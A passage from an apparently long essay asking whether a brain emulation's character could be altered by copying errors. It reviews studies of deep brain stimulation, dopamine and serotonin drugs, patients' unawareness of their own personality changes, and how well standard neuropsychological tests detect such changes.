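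A newer experiment, *Hyperdirect projections from the supplementary motor area mediate subthalamic stimulation effects*, tested 19 patients on a task that required responding to some signals and ignoring others. Under stimulation they reacted faster but responded more often when they should have held back. Both changes were associated with how much the stimulated area overlapped with fibres from a cortical region that helps plan movements. The improvement in movement and the impulsivity may therefore share a pathway, in which case a doctor could not adjust one without affecting the other.

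Responding too soon in a laboratory test is very different from gambling compulsively. *Neuropsychological aspects of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease* cites research in which stimulation made patients decide faster but did not worsen their compulsive behaviour, and sometimes slightly improved it. The review suggests that stimulation mainly affects how quickly people respond, while dopamine drugs affect how they weigh rewards and risks.

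### How often does stimulation change someone?

Ethicists have written a great deal about patients who seemed to become different people after deep brain stimulation. Frederic Gilbert, John Noel Viaña and Claudio Ineichen searched more than 1,500 articles and found that this literature rested on very little original evidence, which authors kept citing from one another. In a reply to their critics, *Deflating the Deep Brain Stimulation Causes Personality Changes Bubble*, they add that researchers who make unfounded claims bear some responsibility if frightened patients refuse a useful operation. Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues (2018), in *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality*, asked how to match ethical claims to the evidence and concluded that claims about personality change should be scaled back but not abandoned.

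The manic patients show that stimulation can change behavior, so the dispute is about how often it does and for how long. A 2006 review led by Yasin Temel reported mania or its milder form in about 4% of patients, but subtler changes are much harder to count.

The most careful attempt is *A Patient-Centered Perspective on Changes in Personal Characteristics After Deep Brain Stimulation* (Merner, Frazier and colleagues, 2024). Before surgery, each patient named the three personal characteristics they most feared losing, such as humour, kindness or independence. The patient and a partner, relative or friend then rated how strongly the patient showed each characteristic before surgery, and again six and 12 months after it. Forty-nine pairs completed the study.

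On average, the ratings rose. Merner and colleagues counted a change at six months as meaningful if it was at least one standard deviation. The patients' own ratings showed 43 such changes, 38 of them increases. The five decreases occurred in four patients. The companions' ratings showed almost the same pattern. Imprecise rating could easily produce five decreases among 147 ratings, and two of the five concerned cognitive abilities and one concerned physical ability, not character.

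This is good evidence that most patients do not lose what they value in themselves, but weaker evidence that they do not change at all. A man who had named humour, kindness and patience might keep all three but start gambling, and his scores would not fall. The study also had no comparison group of patients who did not have surgery.

Two studies from 2025 compared stimulated patients with others. In *Effects of deep brain stimulation on personality and executive function*, Arten and Hamdan (2025) gave a personality questionnaire to 23 patients with stimulators, 23 who took only drugs and 23 healthy people. The stimulated patients were less extraverted than the drug-only patients (average scores of 23.0 and 27.6), but the two groups did not differ reliably on the other four traits. Both patient groups were less agreeable and conscientious than the healthy people. The stimulated patients had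 been ill for 17 years on average, about twice as long as the drug-only patients, so even the difference in extraversion may have come from the disease.

In *Personality Trait Changes After Device-Aided Therapy*, Scharfenort, Hernström and colleagues (2025) asked 17 stimulated patients and their close relatives to recall how the patient had changed. Fourteen of the relatives reported more neuroticism, the tendency to be anxious and emotionally unstable, but so did 11 of the 15 relatives of patients who had no electrodes and received levodopa through a pump into the gut. The threshold for change was also low, because a trait counted as changed if at least one more item had gone up than down.

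Relatives sometimes notice a change soon after surgery. *Personality Changes after Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease* followed 40 patients for three months. Relatives reported that the patients had become more likely to act without thinking ahead, and the patients described themselves as less persistent. In interviews reported in *Parkinson's Disease and Deep Brain Stimulation Have an Impact on My Life*, a few patients and family members described new irritability, euphoria or selfishness. Some of these changes disappeared within months and others remained.

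### The disease, the drugs and the relief

Suppose a retired teacher with Parkinson's disease becomes livelier and more stubborn after surgeons implant an electrode in her brain. The electrode may have changed her character, or she may be returning to how she was before the illness, because Parkinson's makes many people cautious and reserved (*Personality dimensions of patients can change during the course of parkinson's disease*). In Merner and colleagues' study, ratings after surgery moved towards the level that patients remembered from before their illness. The disease can also make it harder to infer what other people think and feel, according to *Cognitive and affective Theory of Mind abilities in Parkinson's disease* (2026), and a family might attribute that to the operation too.

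Doctors also usually cut the dose of dopamine drugs after the operation, which could make a patient less outgoing or less inclined to overspend. A patient who can dress and travel alone again no longer needs a carer, which can unsettle a marriage. In 2006 Michael Schüpbach and colleagues described patients who moved much better after surgery but had trouble with their partners, their work or their sense of themselves. Merner and colleagues found no significant link between changes in valued traits and improvement in movement, so relief from disability probably does not explain most of the changes they saw.

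A randomised trial is the best way to control for the disease's progression, which should be equal in both groups. Lhommee, Wojtecki and Czernecki (2018), in *Behavioural outcomes of subthalamic stimulation and medical therapy versus medical therapy alone*, report on 251 patients in France and Germany, about half of whom received stimulation as well as drugs. After two years, the stimulated group was taking 39% less dopamine medication than at the start, and the other group 21% more. On a behaviour scale, scores for behaviours associated with too much dopamine, such as compulsive gambling and spending, had fallen by 1.26 points in the stimulated group and risen by 1.12 in the other. Apathy and depression changed about equally in both.

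On average, patients given stimulation and lower drug doses behaved better than those given drugs alone. The trial can't separate the effect of the electrode from that of the smaller doses, and everyone knew which patients had been operated on. The average can also improve even if a few patients become manic.

Abilities sometimes decline too. Witt, Daniels and colleagues (2008), in *Neuropsychological and psychiatric changes after deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease*, found in an earlier randomised trial that stimulated patients became less anxious but worse at quickly listing words. Almeida, Herz and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive trajectories in Parkinson's disease patients*, point out that such problems may depend on a combination of disease progression, medication and stimulation settings. Even so, difficulty listing words is minor compared with the change in behaviour of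 the man who ran up debts.

### Dopamine drugs and compulsive gambling

Dopamine drugs reach the whole brain, so they resemble a wrong global setting more closely than an electrode does. The brain converts levodopa, the standard treatment for Parkinson's disease, into dopamine, while dopamine agonists act directly on dopamine receptors. Some people who take these drugs develop an impulse control disorder, in which they cannot stop gambling, shopping, seeking sex or binge eating despite the harm.

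In 2010, Daniel Weintraub and colleagues published a study of how common these disorders were in 3,090 patients at 46 clinics in the United States and Canada.

| Behaviour | Taking an agonist | Not taking one |
|---|---|---|
| Gambling | 6.4% | 2.3% |
| Compulsive buying | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Compulsive sexual behaviour | 4.4% | 1.7% |
| Binge eating | 5.6% | 1.7% |
| Any of the four | 17.1% | 6.9% |

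The agonist would account for a disorder in about one user in ten if the groups were otherwise alike. They differed somewhat because doctors tend to give agonists to younger patients, who are at higher risk anyway, but the association remained after the researchers adjusted for age and other differences. Patients were also more likely to have a disorder if they smoked, were unmarried or had a family history of gambling problems.

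The disease alone does not seem to cause the compulsions. In 2013 Weintraub and colleagues found that about a fifth of newly diagnosed, unmedicated patients had some symptoms of compulsive behavior, no more than in healthy people. Doctors have also seen the same compulsions in people without Parkinson's disease who take agonists for restless legs syndrome.

A one-time survey misses people whose problem has passed or has not yet begun. A 2018 study by Jean-Christophe Corvol and colleagues followed French patients for several years from early in their illness. Of 306 who had no impulse control disorder at the start, an estimated 46% developed one within five years. The figure was 52% for those who had ever taken an agonist and 12% for those who had not. The 12% figure is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 5% to 30%, because few patients had never taken one. Higher doses and longer treatment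 both raised the risk.

Frank's experiment suggests how this might happen. Dopamine cells normally fire less when an outcome is worse than expected, and the brain uses this dip to learn not to repeat the choice. A dopamine agonist keeps stimulating the receptors during the dip, so the brain learns less from a loss. A patient taking one might lose self-control while his memory and arithmetic stay intact, so that he remembers every pound he has lost on slot machines and still feels little reluctance to play again.

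### What happens when the drug stops

In Corvol's study, the disorders gradually resolved after patients stopped taking agonists. This supports the idea that the drug caused them and shows that even a ruinous change in conduct can be temporary. Stopping can be difficult, however. In 2010 Christina Rabinak and Melissa Nirenberg described 26 patients who reduced their agonist dose. Five of them developed anxiety, panic, low mood or drug cravings that other dopamine drugs did not relieve, and all five had previously had an impulse control disorder.

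Some patients have replaced part of their medication with stimulation. *Emerging Interventions in Behavioral Addictions* describes two gamblers who stopped gambling completely within one or two months of starting stimulation and sharply reducing their drugs. In another series, six gamblers also eventually stopped, but two first became manic and gambled more. A few other patients began to gamble, or gambled more, after stimulation despite taking less of the agonist.

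The timing of doses may matter as well as the total. Desjardins, Bastos and colleagues (2025), in *Subcutaneous Apomorphine Infusion Initiation Is Associated with Impulse Control Disorder Attenuation*, found that impulse control disorders eased in French patients after they started an infusion of apomorphine, which is itself an agonist. A steady supply may do less harm than doses that rise and fall, or the infusion may have allowed patients to cut down on other agonists. If timing does matter, an emulation would have to reproduce how dopamine levels vary from moment to moment, not just their average.

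### Serotonin and harming people

In 2010 Molly Crockett and colleagues gave healthy volunteers a single dose of citalopram, an antidepressant that slows the removal of serotonin from synapses. On other days they took a placebo or a drug that acts on a different neuromodulator. The volunteers then judged moral dilemmas like those Koenigs's patients had answered. After citalopram, they were less willing to approve of harming one person directly to save several, the opposite of the shift after ventromedial damage. They also rejected fewer unfair offers in the Ultimatum Game. Both effects were stronger in people who scored high on empathy.

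Lowering serotonin has roughly the opposite effect. *Neuromodulatory Systems and Their Interactions* reports that people turned down more offers after researchers temporarily reduced their serotonin through diet. One explanation, from *How serotonin shapes moral judgment and behavior*, is that serotonin helps hold back actions that might lead to something unpleasant. People normally hesitate when they expect a punishment, and even a modest reduction in serotonin can abolish that hesitation. Extra serotonin might then make the thought of hurting someone a stronger deterrent.

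Some ethicists worried that citalopram would stop people from using force even against a terrorist. *Normal Human Variation* replies that the evidence came from imaginary cases in which the victim was innocent and people often disagreed about the right answer, so it didn't show how anyone would respond to a terrorist.

*Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm* (Crockett, Siegel and colleagues, 2015) describes a later experiment with real pain, in which volunteers traded money against electric shocks to themselves or a stranger. After a placebo, people would give up about 35p to spare themselves a shock and 44p to spare the stranger one. Citalopram raised these amounts to about 60p and 73p. After levodopa, people paid about 35p in either case, so the extra concern for the stranger had gone.

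These are sizeable shifts from one pill, but they involved small sums and lasted at most a few hours. Neither experiment tested whether the shifts would persist in someone who took the drug every day, so neither shows a change in character.

### Serotonin and personality

In a trial published in 2009, Tony Tang and colleagues studied longer treatment in 240 people with depression. They randomly assigned 120 to paroxetine, another antidepressant that acts on serotonin, 60 to a placebo and 60 to cognitive therapy. The placebo group's depression fell by about 1.2 standard deviations, but its neuroticism fell by only 0.18. Compared with placebo patients whose depression had improved equally, those on paroxetine reported 6.8 times as much change in neuroticism and 3.5 times as much in extraversion.

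The ratios look enormous partly because the placebo group hardly changed. The personality scores were also all self-reported, and people who no longer feel wretched may describe themselves as calmer and more sociable without having changed much otherwise. However, *Specific Pharmacological Effects of Paroxetine Comprise Psychological but Not Somatic Symptoms* found that paroxetine reduced neuroticism more than a placebo did, even after accounting for patients' psychological symptoms.

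The finding may not extend to people who are well. *Effect of Chronic Escitalopram versus Placebo on Personality Traits* tested a closely related drug in healthy relatives of people with depression and found no major direct effect on neuroticism. These volunteers were not especially neurotic at the start, so there was less neuroticism to reduce. *Personality change in a trial of psilocybin therapy v. escitalopram treatment* reports that depressed patients were less neurotic, impulsive and disagreeable, and more open, after six weeks on escitalopram. That trial compared escitalopram with psilocybin, not a placebo, so some of the change may have come from recovery from depression.

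Nothing in these studies resembles psychopathy, a lasting pattern of callousness, manipulation and lack of remorse. People on paroxetine became less anxious and more outgoing. Citalopram made volunteers more reluctant to hurt others, and even volunteers on levodopa gave up as much money to protect a stranger as to protect themselves.

In 2004 Jeffrey Meyer and colleagues used brain scans to show that ordinary doses of five antidepressants, including citalopram and paroxetine, occupy about 80% of the serotonin transporters, the proteins that clear serotonin from synapses. A drastic change to one part of the serotonin system can therefore leave a person's character largely as it was. But a living brain compensates for the change. When serotonin builds up, the cells that release it fire less, and their receptors adapt over the following weeks. An emulation that lacked this feedback might react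 far more strongly if its transporters were wrong by the same amount.

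## Would the changed person notice?

Relatives, not the patients, noticed the two cases of mild mania after deep brain stimulation. The obvious way to check whether copying had changed an emulation's character would be to ask it whether it still felt like itself. How far its answer could be trusted depends on whether people can notice such changes in themselves, and many patients cannot.

Neurologists call unawareness of one's own deficit anosognosia. Joseph Babinski, a French neurologist, coined the word for stroke patients who were unaware that one side of their body was paralysed. The term now also covers unawareness of changes in thinking and behaviour (Pia, Amador and colleagues, 2026, *Anosognosia in neurological and psychiatric disorders*).

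### Unaware, indifferent or hiding it

Suppose a man has grown cold towards his children since a brain injury but says he is the same father as ever. If he has anosognosia, he believes this. If he is in denial, he has some idea of the truth but avoids it because it is painful. He might also know he has changed and hide it, as the schoolteacher with the tumour did.

Another man might agree that he has become colder but not mind, an indifference doctors call anosodiaphoria. According to *Psychological and Cognitive Markers of Behavioral Variant Frontotemporal Dementia* (Johnen and Bertoux, 2019), patients with bvFTD rarely bring up their symptoms, and some stay unmoved when a doctor tells them what their behaviour has done to their family. An indifferent emulation might admit that it had changed if asked, but would see no reason to bring it up.

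Doctors find these states hard to tell apart. *Anosognosia and avoidant coping do not impact work in early Huntington's disease* (2025) used several methods to look for anosognosia in people with the gene for Huntington's disease, an inherited disorder that damages the basal ganglia. About a quarter had it or were suspected of having it, but the methods mostly identified different people, and psychologists were more willing than physicians to judge that someone had it. Patients could also be unaware of one symptom, such as involuntary movements, but well aware of another, such as apathy.

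### How to measure awareness

Most researchers measure self-awareness by subtracting an informant's rating of the patient from the patient's own rating, or by comparing how patients predict they will do on a test with how they actually do. Others rely on a structured interview or a clinician's judgement. *Insight and executive functions in acquired brain injury* (Sigala, Cobandag and colleagues, 2026) reports that these approaches agree only moderately with one another, and that 30–50% of people with moderate to severe head injuries have impaired self-awareness. For Alzheimer's disease, *The association between anosognosia and neuropsychiatric symptoms in neurodegenerative dementias* (2025) gives a range of 20% to 80%, and attributes the spread to differences in method and in how ill the patients were.

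The second kind of gap is measured against an objective test score, but there is no such score for kindness, so studies of character usually depend on an informant. Healthy people have gaps too. Juskenaite, Quinette and colleagues (2016), in *Preserved Self-Evaluation in Amnesia Supports Access to the Self through Introspective Computation*, point out that most people see themselves as better than average on desirable traits, and that others usually disagree. *Development of the Clinical Insight Questionnaire* (2025) reports that healthy older people tend to be pessimistic about their own cognition. A patient's gap therefore means little unless it is compared with the gap in a healthy group.

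Differences between patients' and relatives' ratings can easily mislead. In a brain injury trial reported in *Family member reported symptom burden, predictors of caregiver burden and treatment effects* (2024), patients and relatives gave almost identical average ratings of how well the patients coped with everyday life (117.9 and 118.9). But 46.6% of the patients rated themselves higher than their relative did, which the paper treats as a possible sign of reduced awareness. If patients and relatives disagreed at random, about half the patients would rate themselves higher, so the percentage alone is hardly evidence of reduced awareness.

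### Describing the person they used to be

*Self awareness and personality change in dementia* (Rankin, Baldwin and colleagues, 2005) compared people's ratings of their own personality with a close relative's ratings. The participants were 12 people with the frontal form of frontotemporal dementia (now called bvFTD), ten with early Alzheimer's disease and 11 healthy older people. Each person rated how well a list of adjectives described them. The relative completed the same questionnaire twice, describing the person as they were now and as they had been before the illness. The answers gave scores on eight traits, on a scale with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10.

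S is the person's self-rating, N is the relative's rating of the person now, and B is the relative's rating of the person before the illness. S − N is the error in self-knowledge, N − B is the change in personality, and the two add up to S − B. S will be close to N if the person is aware of the change, and close to B if they describe their old self.

Relatives of the bvFTD patients reported that the patients' aloofness had risen by an average of 21.9 points. The patients rated their own aloofness 20.7 points lower than their relatives now did, only 1.3 points from how the relatives remembered them. The table gives the average differences for the six traits on which Rankin and colleagues judged that the patients' answers were closer to their old personality.

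| Trait | Self-rating minus relative's rating now (S − N) | Self-rating minus relative's rating before the illness (S − B) |
|---|---|---|
| Aloof, introverted | −20.7 | +1.3 |
| Sociable, extraverted | +18.8 | −2.6 |
| Cold-hearted | −15.5 | −4.8 |
| Unassured, submissive | −15.4 | +1.2 |
| Warm, agreeable | +12.3 | +4.9 |
| Assured, dominant | +8.9 | −7.1 |

The remaining two traits were ties. The researchers had decided to count differences of less than two points as ties, so dominance should also be a tie, which leaves five clear cases. The Alzheimer's patients described their past selves more closely than their present selves on four traits, while the healthy people did so on none.

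The patients' self-descriptions match their relatives' memories too well to be random answers, but the match doesn't prove that the patients' self-image was outdated. The two descriptions would also agree if the patients flattered themselves and the relatives remembered the past fondly. The Alzheimer's patients are a weak check on this. They described their present coldness accurately, but their relatives thought they had become slightly less cold, so an accurate description didn't require them to admit a change for the worse.

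Sollberger, Rosen and colleagues (2014), in *Neural substrates of socioemotional self-awareness in neurodegenerative disease*, found the same pattern in a larger group from the same San Francisco clinic. They asked about concern for other people, using statements such as "I would describe myself as a pretty soft-hearted person". Compared with their relatives' ratings, the 28 patients with bvFTD overrated themselves by 5.8 points on average, whereas healthy people underrated themselves by 0.8. On average, the self-ratings of these patients and of 16 with the semantic variant of primary progressive aphasia were within 0.25 points of how their relatives remembered them.

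Overrating was also associated with shrinkage at the front of the right temporal lobe, and patients who had lost more concern tended to overrate themselves more (a correlation of 0.68). Some of that correlation is automatic, because both measures use the relative's current rating. A relative who rated too harshly would make a patient look both more changed and less aware.

### Good manners in theory

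Beer, John and colleagues (2006), in *Orbitofrontal Cortex and Social Behavior*, observed patients' inappropriate behavior directly, without relying on relatives' reports. They tested four men with damage to both orbitofrontal regions, four people with damage to the outer side of one frontal lobe, and eight healthy people. Participants first said how much personal information they would reveal if a stranger asked them various questions. A stranger then asked them nine questions, such as when they had last cried in front of someone, and they could skip any of them.

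The men with orbitofrontal damage had given much the same answers as everyone else about what to tell a stranger, but they revealed too much in the conversation. Three trained judges, who did not know that anyone had a brain injury, read the transcripts and rated these men's answers as more inappropriate than those of their healthy counterparts or the other patients. The men thought better of their own behaviour than the judges did. *Three Ways in Which Midline Regions Contribute to Self-Evaluation* describes an earlier study in which patients with similar damage teased strangers inappropriately and were prouder of their behaviour than healthy people were of theirs.

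Everyone then watched a video of their own conversation. Embarrassment rose more in the men with orbitofrontal damage than in the comparison groups. The groups did not differ in how much their fear, anger, disgust or amusement changed. This suggests that the men with orbitofrontal damage could still feel embarrassed but had not noticed, while they were talking, that they were doing anything embarrassing.

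Beer and colleagues did not ask the men to judge their behaviour again after the video, although people often cite it as having restored their insight. The researchers acknowledge that the men may just have disliked seeing themselves on screen. The study had only four patients, all injured more than 20 years earlier, so the result is a promising lead at most. Two of the men had been in road accidents and might have had diffuse axonal injury, although their scans showed no sign of it.

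### Why the change goes unnoticed

To notice that he has become rude, a man has to recognize that a remark was out of place, feel that it matters, and revise his opinion of himself. Brain damage could disrupt any of these steps.

The video experiment favours a failure to monitor errors. Sigala and colleagues cite a review of head injury studies that also supports this explanation. Poor self-awareness was associated with weak executive function in 12 of 15 studies. However, in a trial with 98 people who had head injuries, a training programme improved executive function but not self-awareness. Self-monitoring may therefore be a separate skill from executive function, or both may depend on something else.

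The best evidence that some patients lack an emotional signal comes from *Mistakes, Too Few to Mention?* (Scherling, Zakrzewski and colleagues, 2017). The researchers filmed people's faces and measured their sweating as they played a button-pressing game. Players were told to press one button when an X appeared but a different one if a beep followed it. If they pressed too early, they were supposed to correct the mistake at once. The computer adjusted the delay before the beep so that everyone made roughly the same number of errors.

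The 17 patients with bvFTD corrected 94% of their errors and healthy people corrected 99.4%, a difference that was not statistically reliable. The patients also slowed down normally after a mistake. But they did not sweat more when they made one, or show the embarrassment or amusement that healthy people showed. They evidently registered the error, but it seemed not to matter to them in the usual way.

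Mistiming a button press is very different from insulting someone at dinner, and the researchers left out anyone who corrected fewer than half of their errors, which may have excluded patients with poor monitoring. A missing emotional reaction also can't explain every case of anosognosia, because the condition is common in Alzheimer's disease, and the Alzheimer's patients in the study showed normal facial reactions to their mistakes.

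For them, the likelier problem is failing to update their self-image. Juskenaite and colleagues describe KR, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whose account of her own personality matched her family's memories of her rather than her current behaviour. She could describe her daughter's character accurately, but not that of a carer she had known for two and a half years. She seems to have lost the ability to learn what anyone was like, including herself. Sigala and colleagues call a self-image that has stopped updating in this way a "petrified self". They also report that people with brain injuries sometimes judge their performance correctly at the time but later return to their old beliefs about it.

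People with poor memory for events can still update their self-image. A motorcycle accident left a man called KC with no memory of his own experiences and profoundly changed his personality. More than ten years later, his description of himself matched his mother's account of his present personality, not his old one. He may have gradually absorbed facts about himself without remembering how he learned them. Juskenaite and colleagues suggest another possibility, which they call introspective computation. A person who wants to know whether he is patient can imagine waiting in a long queue and sense how he would react, without consulting any memory of himself.

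If people can do this, someone whose character had just changed might be able to discover the change quickly. Juskenaite and colleagues knew of no study that had tested patients soon enough afterwards to find out.

### Patients who do notice

Some people keep part of their insight even after extensive frontal damage. The man who was struck by an iron bar at age nine could not control his temper, but he understood it well enough to plan around it. Bahia and colleagues report that he had suicidal thoughts after he punched his son, and that he avoided apologising to friends he had attacked because he feared he would attack them again if they scolded him.

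Awareness can also persist in bvFTD. *Living with a Diagnosis of Behavioural-Variant Frontotemporal Dementia* reports interviews with five people who described bewilderment and some sense that they had changed, though people who agree to a long interview about their illness are probably more aware than most. *Explicit and implicit monitoring in neurodegeneration and stroke* (2019) notes that patients with frontal damage may report their illness correctly but misjudge how it affects their lives. Sigala and colleagues give the example of a patient who agrees that he should not drive but keeps asking his family for the car keys.

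After a head injury, patients often become more aware of how they have changed, especially during the first year. They tend to recognise changes in thinking and behaviour before emotional and social ones. Rehabilitation guidelines recommend feedback on performance, and video works better than spoken comments. But some patients remain unaware for more than five years or for life, according to *Emotional Status in Relation to Metacognitive Self-Awareness and Level of Functional Disability* (2025). Those who become more aware also tend to be more anxious and depressed, which gives them a reason to avoid the subject.

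### Relatives get it wrong too

All the studies that compare a patient's account with an informant's treat the informant as correct. But an exhausted wife may rate her husband as colder than he is. Carers are under more strain when a patient lacks insight, so the patients who seem least aware may have the most exhausted relatives. Hindsight can also distort the comparison, as when a family recalls early signs of a new faith.

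Patients and relatives can also both be right about different things. In the 2024 brain injury trial, relatives named more emotional and social problems than the patients did, and fewer physical and cognitive ones. A patient's wife is better placed than he is to know what he is like to live with, though he knows best how tired he is.

Observers like Beer's judges avoid the problem of strain, but they see a person for only half an hour. Doctors rarely have ratings from before an illness, but the builders of an emulation could collect them from the original person and several relatives before the scan.

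### What an emulation's word would be worth

An emulation would inherit the original's self-image along with the original's memories, so on its first day it would probably describe the original's character whether or not it still had it. Most patients in these studies had months or years of other people's reactions to learn from before a researcher tested them, but a new emulation would have had none. Even an emulation with excellent self-monitoring would need some time to notice itself behaving differently, unless it could detect the change by introspection.

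An emulation might also feel like itself for reasons that have little to do with character. Mograbi, Huntley and Critchley (2021), in *Self-awareness in Dementia*, divide self-awareness into several processes, including the sense of owning a body and the sense of causing one's own actions. Both remain relatively intact in dementia, even when people lose much of their autobiographical memory. An emulation that remembered the original's childhood and felt in control of its actions could sincerely say it was the same person even if it had lost the original's concern for others.

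An emulation's report that it feels like itself is weaker evidence of fidelity if an error that changed it would also have damaged its self-monitoring. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an emulation is equally likely to be faithful or changed, and that a faithful one would say it felt like itself 95% of the time. If a changed emulation with intact self-monitoring would say so only 20% of the time, that report raises the probability that the emulation is faithful from 50% to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.20), or about 83%. If the error had also damaged its self-monitoring, a changed emulation might say so 90% of the time, and the report would raise the probability only to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90), or about 51%.

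The builders would not know in advance which of these applied. The patients' cases suggest that the builders should expect the worse case for errors in the orbitofrontal cortex and the regions that bvFTD affects first, because damage there can change how people treat others and also keep them from noticing the change. If an error only made the emulation forgetful or slow, its own report would probably be much better evidence, at least once it had tried to do some work.

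A report from the emulation that it felt different would deserve more attention. With the same numbers, such a report would raise the probability of a change from 50% to about 94% if self-monitoring was intact, and to about 67% even if it was damaged. But these figures assume that a faithful emulation would rarely report feeling different, and a person who had just lost their body might well do so at first.

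## Would standard tests detect the change?

EVR, the accountant with the tumour, did very well on the tests psychologists give patients while his working life collapsed. An emulation's builders might prefer these tests to its own account of itself, which may be weak evidence. The reasons EVR passed suggest which tests an emulation with a similar fault would also pass.

### What the tests require

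An intelligence test consists of short problems, such as defining a word or copying a pattern with blocks. In a typical memory test, the examiner reads out a list of words and asks for them again half an hour later. In the Stroop test, people see colour words printed in the wrong colour, such as "red" in green ink, and have to name the colour of the ink while suppressing the habit of reading the word. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, people have to work out more for themselves, but they know there is a rule to find, and they learn after every card whether they sorted it correctly.

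In each case, the examiner chooses the goal, presents one problem at a time and decides when to stop. Wrong answers don't affect the person's job or friendships. EVR had trouble deciding what was worth doing and when he had done enough of it. A man who can spend a whole day shaving may still sort cards well when a psychologist starts and ends the task. *Executive Functions and Emotion–Attention Interaction in Assessment of Brain Health* adds that testing rooms are usually calm or supportive, whereas people often have to plan and control themselves when they are upset.

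Burgess, Alderman and colleagues (2006), in *The case for the development and use of “ecologically valid” measures*, point out that the card-sorting and Stroop tests were adapted from procedures used in much older lines of research. They consider the tests useful but doubt that these are the best ones for a clinic.

### The frontal lobe paradox

Clinicians call it the "frontal lobe paradox" when patients do well in interviews and office tests but cannot manage their daily lives. *Decisions Decisions Decisions* (Ryan Morgan, 2020) traces the idea to Walsh in 1985, and an older name for it, the "knowing-doing dissociation", to Teuber in 1964.

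The paradox can be dangerous when professionals judge from a short conversation whether someone can live alone. Technology Networks' *Frontal lobe paradox* describes a woman with a serious brain injury who persuaded several of them that she could. Their questions had given her the structure she needed to sound competent, but she could not make her own meals or remember to take medication she needed to stay alive, and she died at home soon afterwards.

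Research on the paradox is thin. Newstead, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *The Paradox of the Frontal Lobe Paradox*, screened 20,537 search results and found only 28 relevant documents. Half of the academic ones were more than 30 years old. Many of the newer ones were position papers that relied on a handful of old cases, including EVR's, or on earlier position papers. Newstead and colleagues accept that ordinary tests miss some effects of frontal damage. But the literature doesn't show how often this happens, so it can't be used to estimate what share of faulty emulations would pass the tests.

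### Errands without help

Tim Shallice and Paul Burgess tried to recreate the difficulty missing from standard tests in *Deficits in strategy application following frontal lobe damage in man* (1991). They studied three people with head injuries involving the front of the brain. All three had IQ scores above 112, and two also did well on a range of tests meant to detect frontal damage.

Shallice and Burgess gave the three patients two tests in which they had to organise their own work. In the Six Element Test, they had to divide their time among six simple tasks. The Multiple Errands Test took place in a real shopping area, where they had to buy certain items, find out and write down information, and be at a particular place at a set time, while obeying rules such as spending as little as possible. None of the errands was hard by itself, but the patients did much worse than nine healthy people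 and typically spent too long on one task.

Shallice and Burgess ruled out poor memory and lack of motivation. They concluded that the patients could form an intention but not bring it back to mind later unless something in the situation prompted them. A man with this problem might plan to phone his sister at noon and remember the plan if asked, but still not make the call.

*Complex functions of human lateral frontopolar cortex* (Chau, Law and colleagues, 2025) describes similar results in people with damage to the front tip of the frontal lobes. Eighteen such patients did about as well as expected on a structured planning puzzle, but poorly when they had to plan a trip for an imaginary couple within limits on time and money. Another patient, an architect, had average or better scores on a wide range of tests but could no longer produce designs and had to retire.

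Three patients could have been exceptional, so Alderman (2003) gave an easier version of the test to a broader range of neurological patients and to 46 healthy people (*Ecological validity of a simplified version of the multiple errands shopping test*). The patients did worse, even after the analysis allowed for differences in IQ. Some broke rules and others left errands undone, and these two patterns were associated with different problems in everyday life. Many patients passed the traditional frontal tests but failed the errands, and these patients tended to have visible problems in daily life. However, Monash Health's *Validity of the MET* (2024) notes that in an earlier study of a hospital version, one other test was related to everyday difficulties almost as closely as the errands test was.

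The test requires time, transport and the cooperation of local shops, as *Virtual Reality for Enhanced Ecological Validity and Experimental Control* points out. An emulation could do its errands in a simulated shop, which would remove most of these obstacles. But the original person would have to use the same simulated shop before the scan, because people behave somewhat differently in virtual and real settings.

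A greater limitation is that running errands well takes organisation but not much kindness. *Developing and Validating a Big-Store Multiple Errands Test* (Antoniak, Clores and colleagues, 2019) reports a test scored by counting missed errands, inefficient ones and breaches of nine explicit rules. Two raters agreed closely on the scores, but the team left out breaches of social rules because observers find them hard to rate reliably. A shopper who insulted the cashier could get full marks. The test might detect EVR's fault, but it would probably miss a bookkeeper who runs the office smoothly and steals from it.

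### Gambling with play money

The Iowa Gambling Task tests something closer to character because players must resist the temptation of a larger immediate reward to do well. They start with $2,000 in play money and draw 100 cards from four decks. Each card from a bad deck wins $100, but every ten cards also bring $1,250 in losses, for a net loss of $250. A good deck pays only $50 a card, but its losses are only $250 per ten cards, for a net gain of $250.

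*The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* (Bechara, Damasio and colleagues, 2005) answered Maia and McClelland's criticism by pointing out that they had tested only healthy people and had not measured sweating. That is a fair defence of the hypothesis, but there are other problems with using the task to check an individual.

Many different conditions lower the score. *It's All in How You Think About It* lists head injury, bipolar disorder, obsessive compulsive disorder, substance abuse and attention deficit disorder, among others. It is therefore hard to tell from a bad result what has gone wrong. A good result is not very reassuring either, since MJ played normally despite his rages. *Reexamining the Validity and Reliability of the Clinical Version* (Lin, Song and colleagues, 2013) reports evidence that a player's emotional state also affects the result, and an emulation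 might well be in an unusual emotional state in its first week.

The task also depends on the player not knowing which decks are good. If the original person played it before the scan to provide a baseline, a faithful emulation would remember which decks those were. The builders would need several equally difficult versions, different enough that playing one did not help much with the next.

### Faces and faux pas

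Neurologists who see people with bvFTD have tried to test social understanding directly. In the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test, people look at photographs of the area around someone's eyes and choose which of four adjectives best describes what that person is thinking or feeling. *A Modified Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test* (Schroeter, Pawelke and colleagues, 2018) compared a 24-photograph version with other tests in 86 patients with bvFTD and 43 healthy people. The patients averaged 10.8 correct answers and the healthy people 16.7.

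The table gives the area under the curve (AUC) for each measure, which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient scores worse than a randomly chosen healthy person. An AUC of 1 means the measure separated the two groups perfectly, and 0.5 means it did no better than chance.

| Measure | What it involves | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Stroop test | Naming ink colours | 0.698 |
| Trail Making Test | Alternating between numbers and letters | 0.707 |
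| Five-point test | Drawing many different patterns | 0.812 |
| Modified eyes test | Judging thoughts and feelings from photographs | 0.895 |
| Letter fluency | Listing words that begin with "s" | 0.937 |
| Category fluency | Listing animals | 0.948 |
| Self-report questionnaires | Rating one's own behaviour | 0.674–0.823 |
| Informant questionnaires | Rating the patient's behaviour | 0.957–0.978 |

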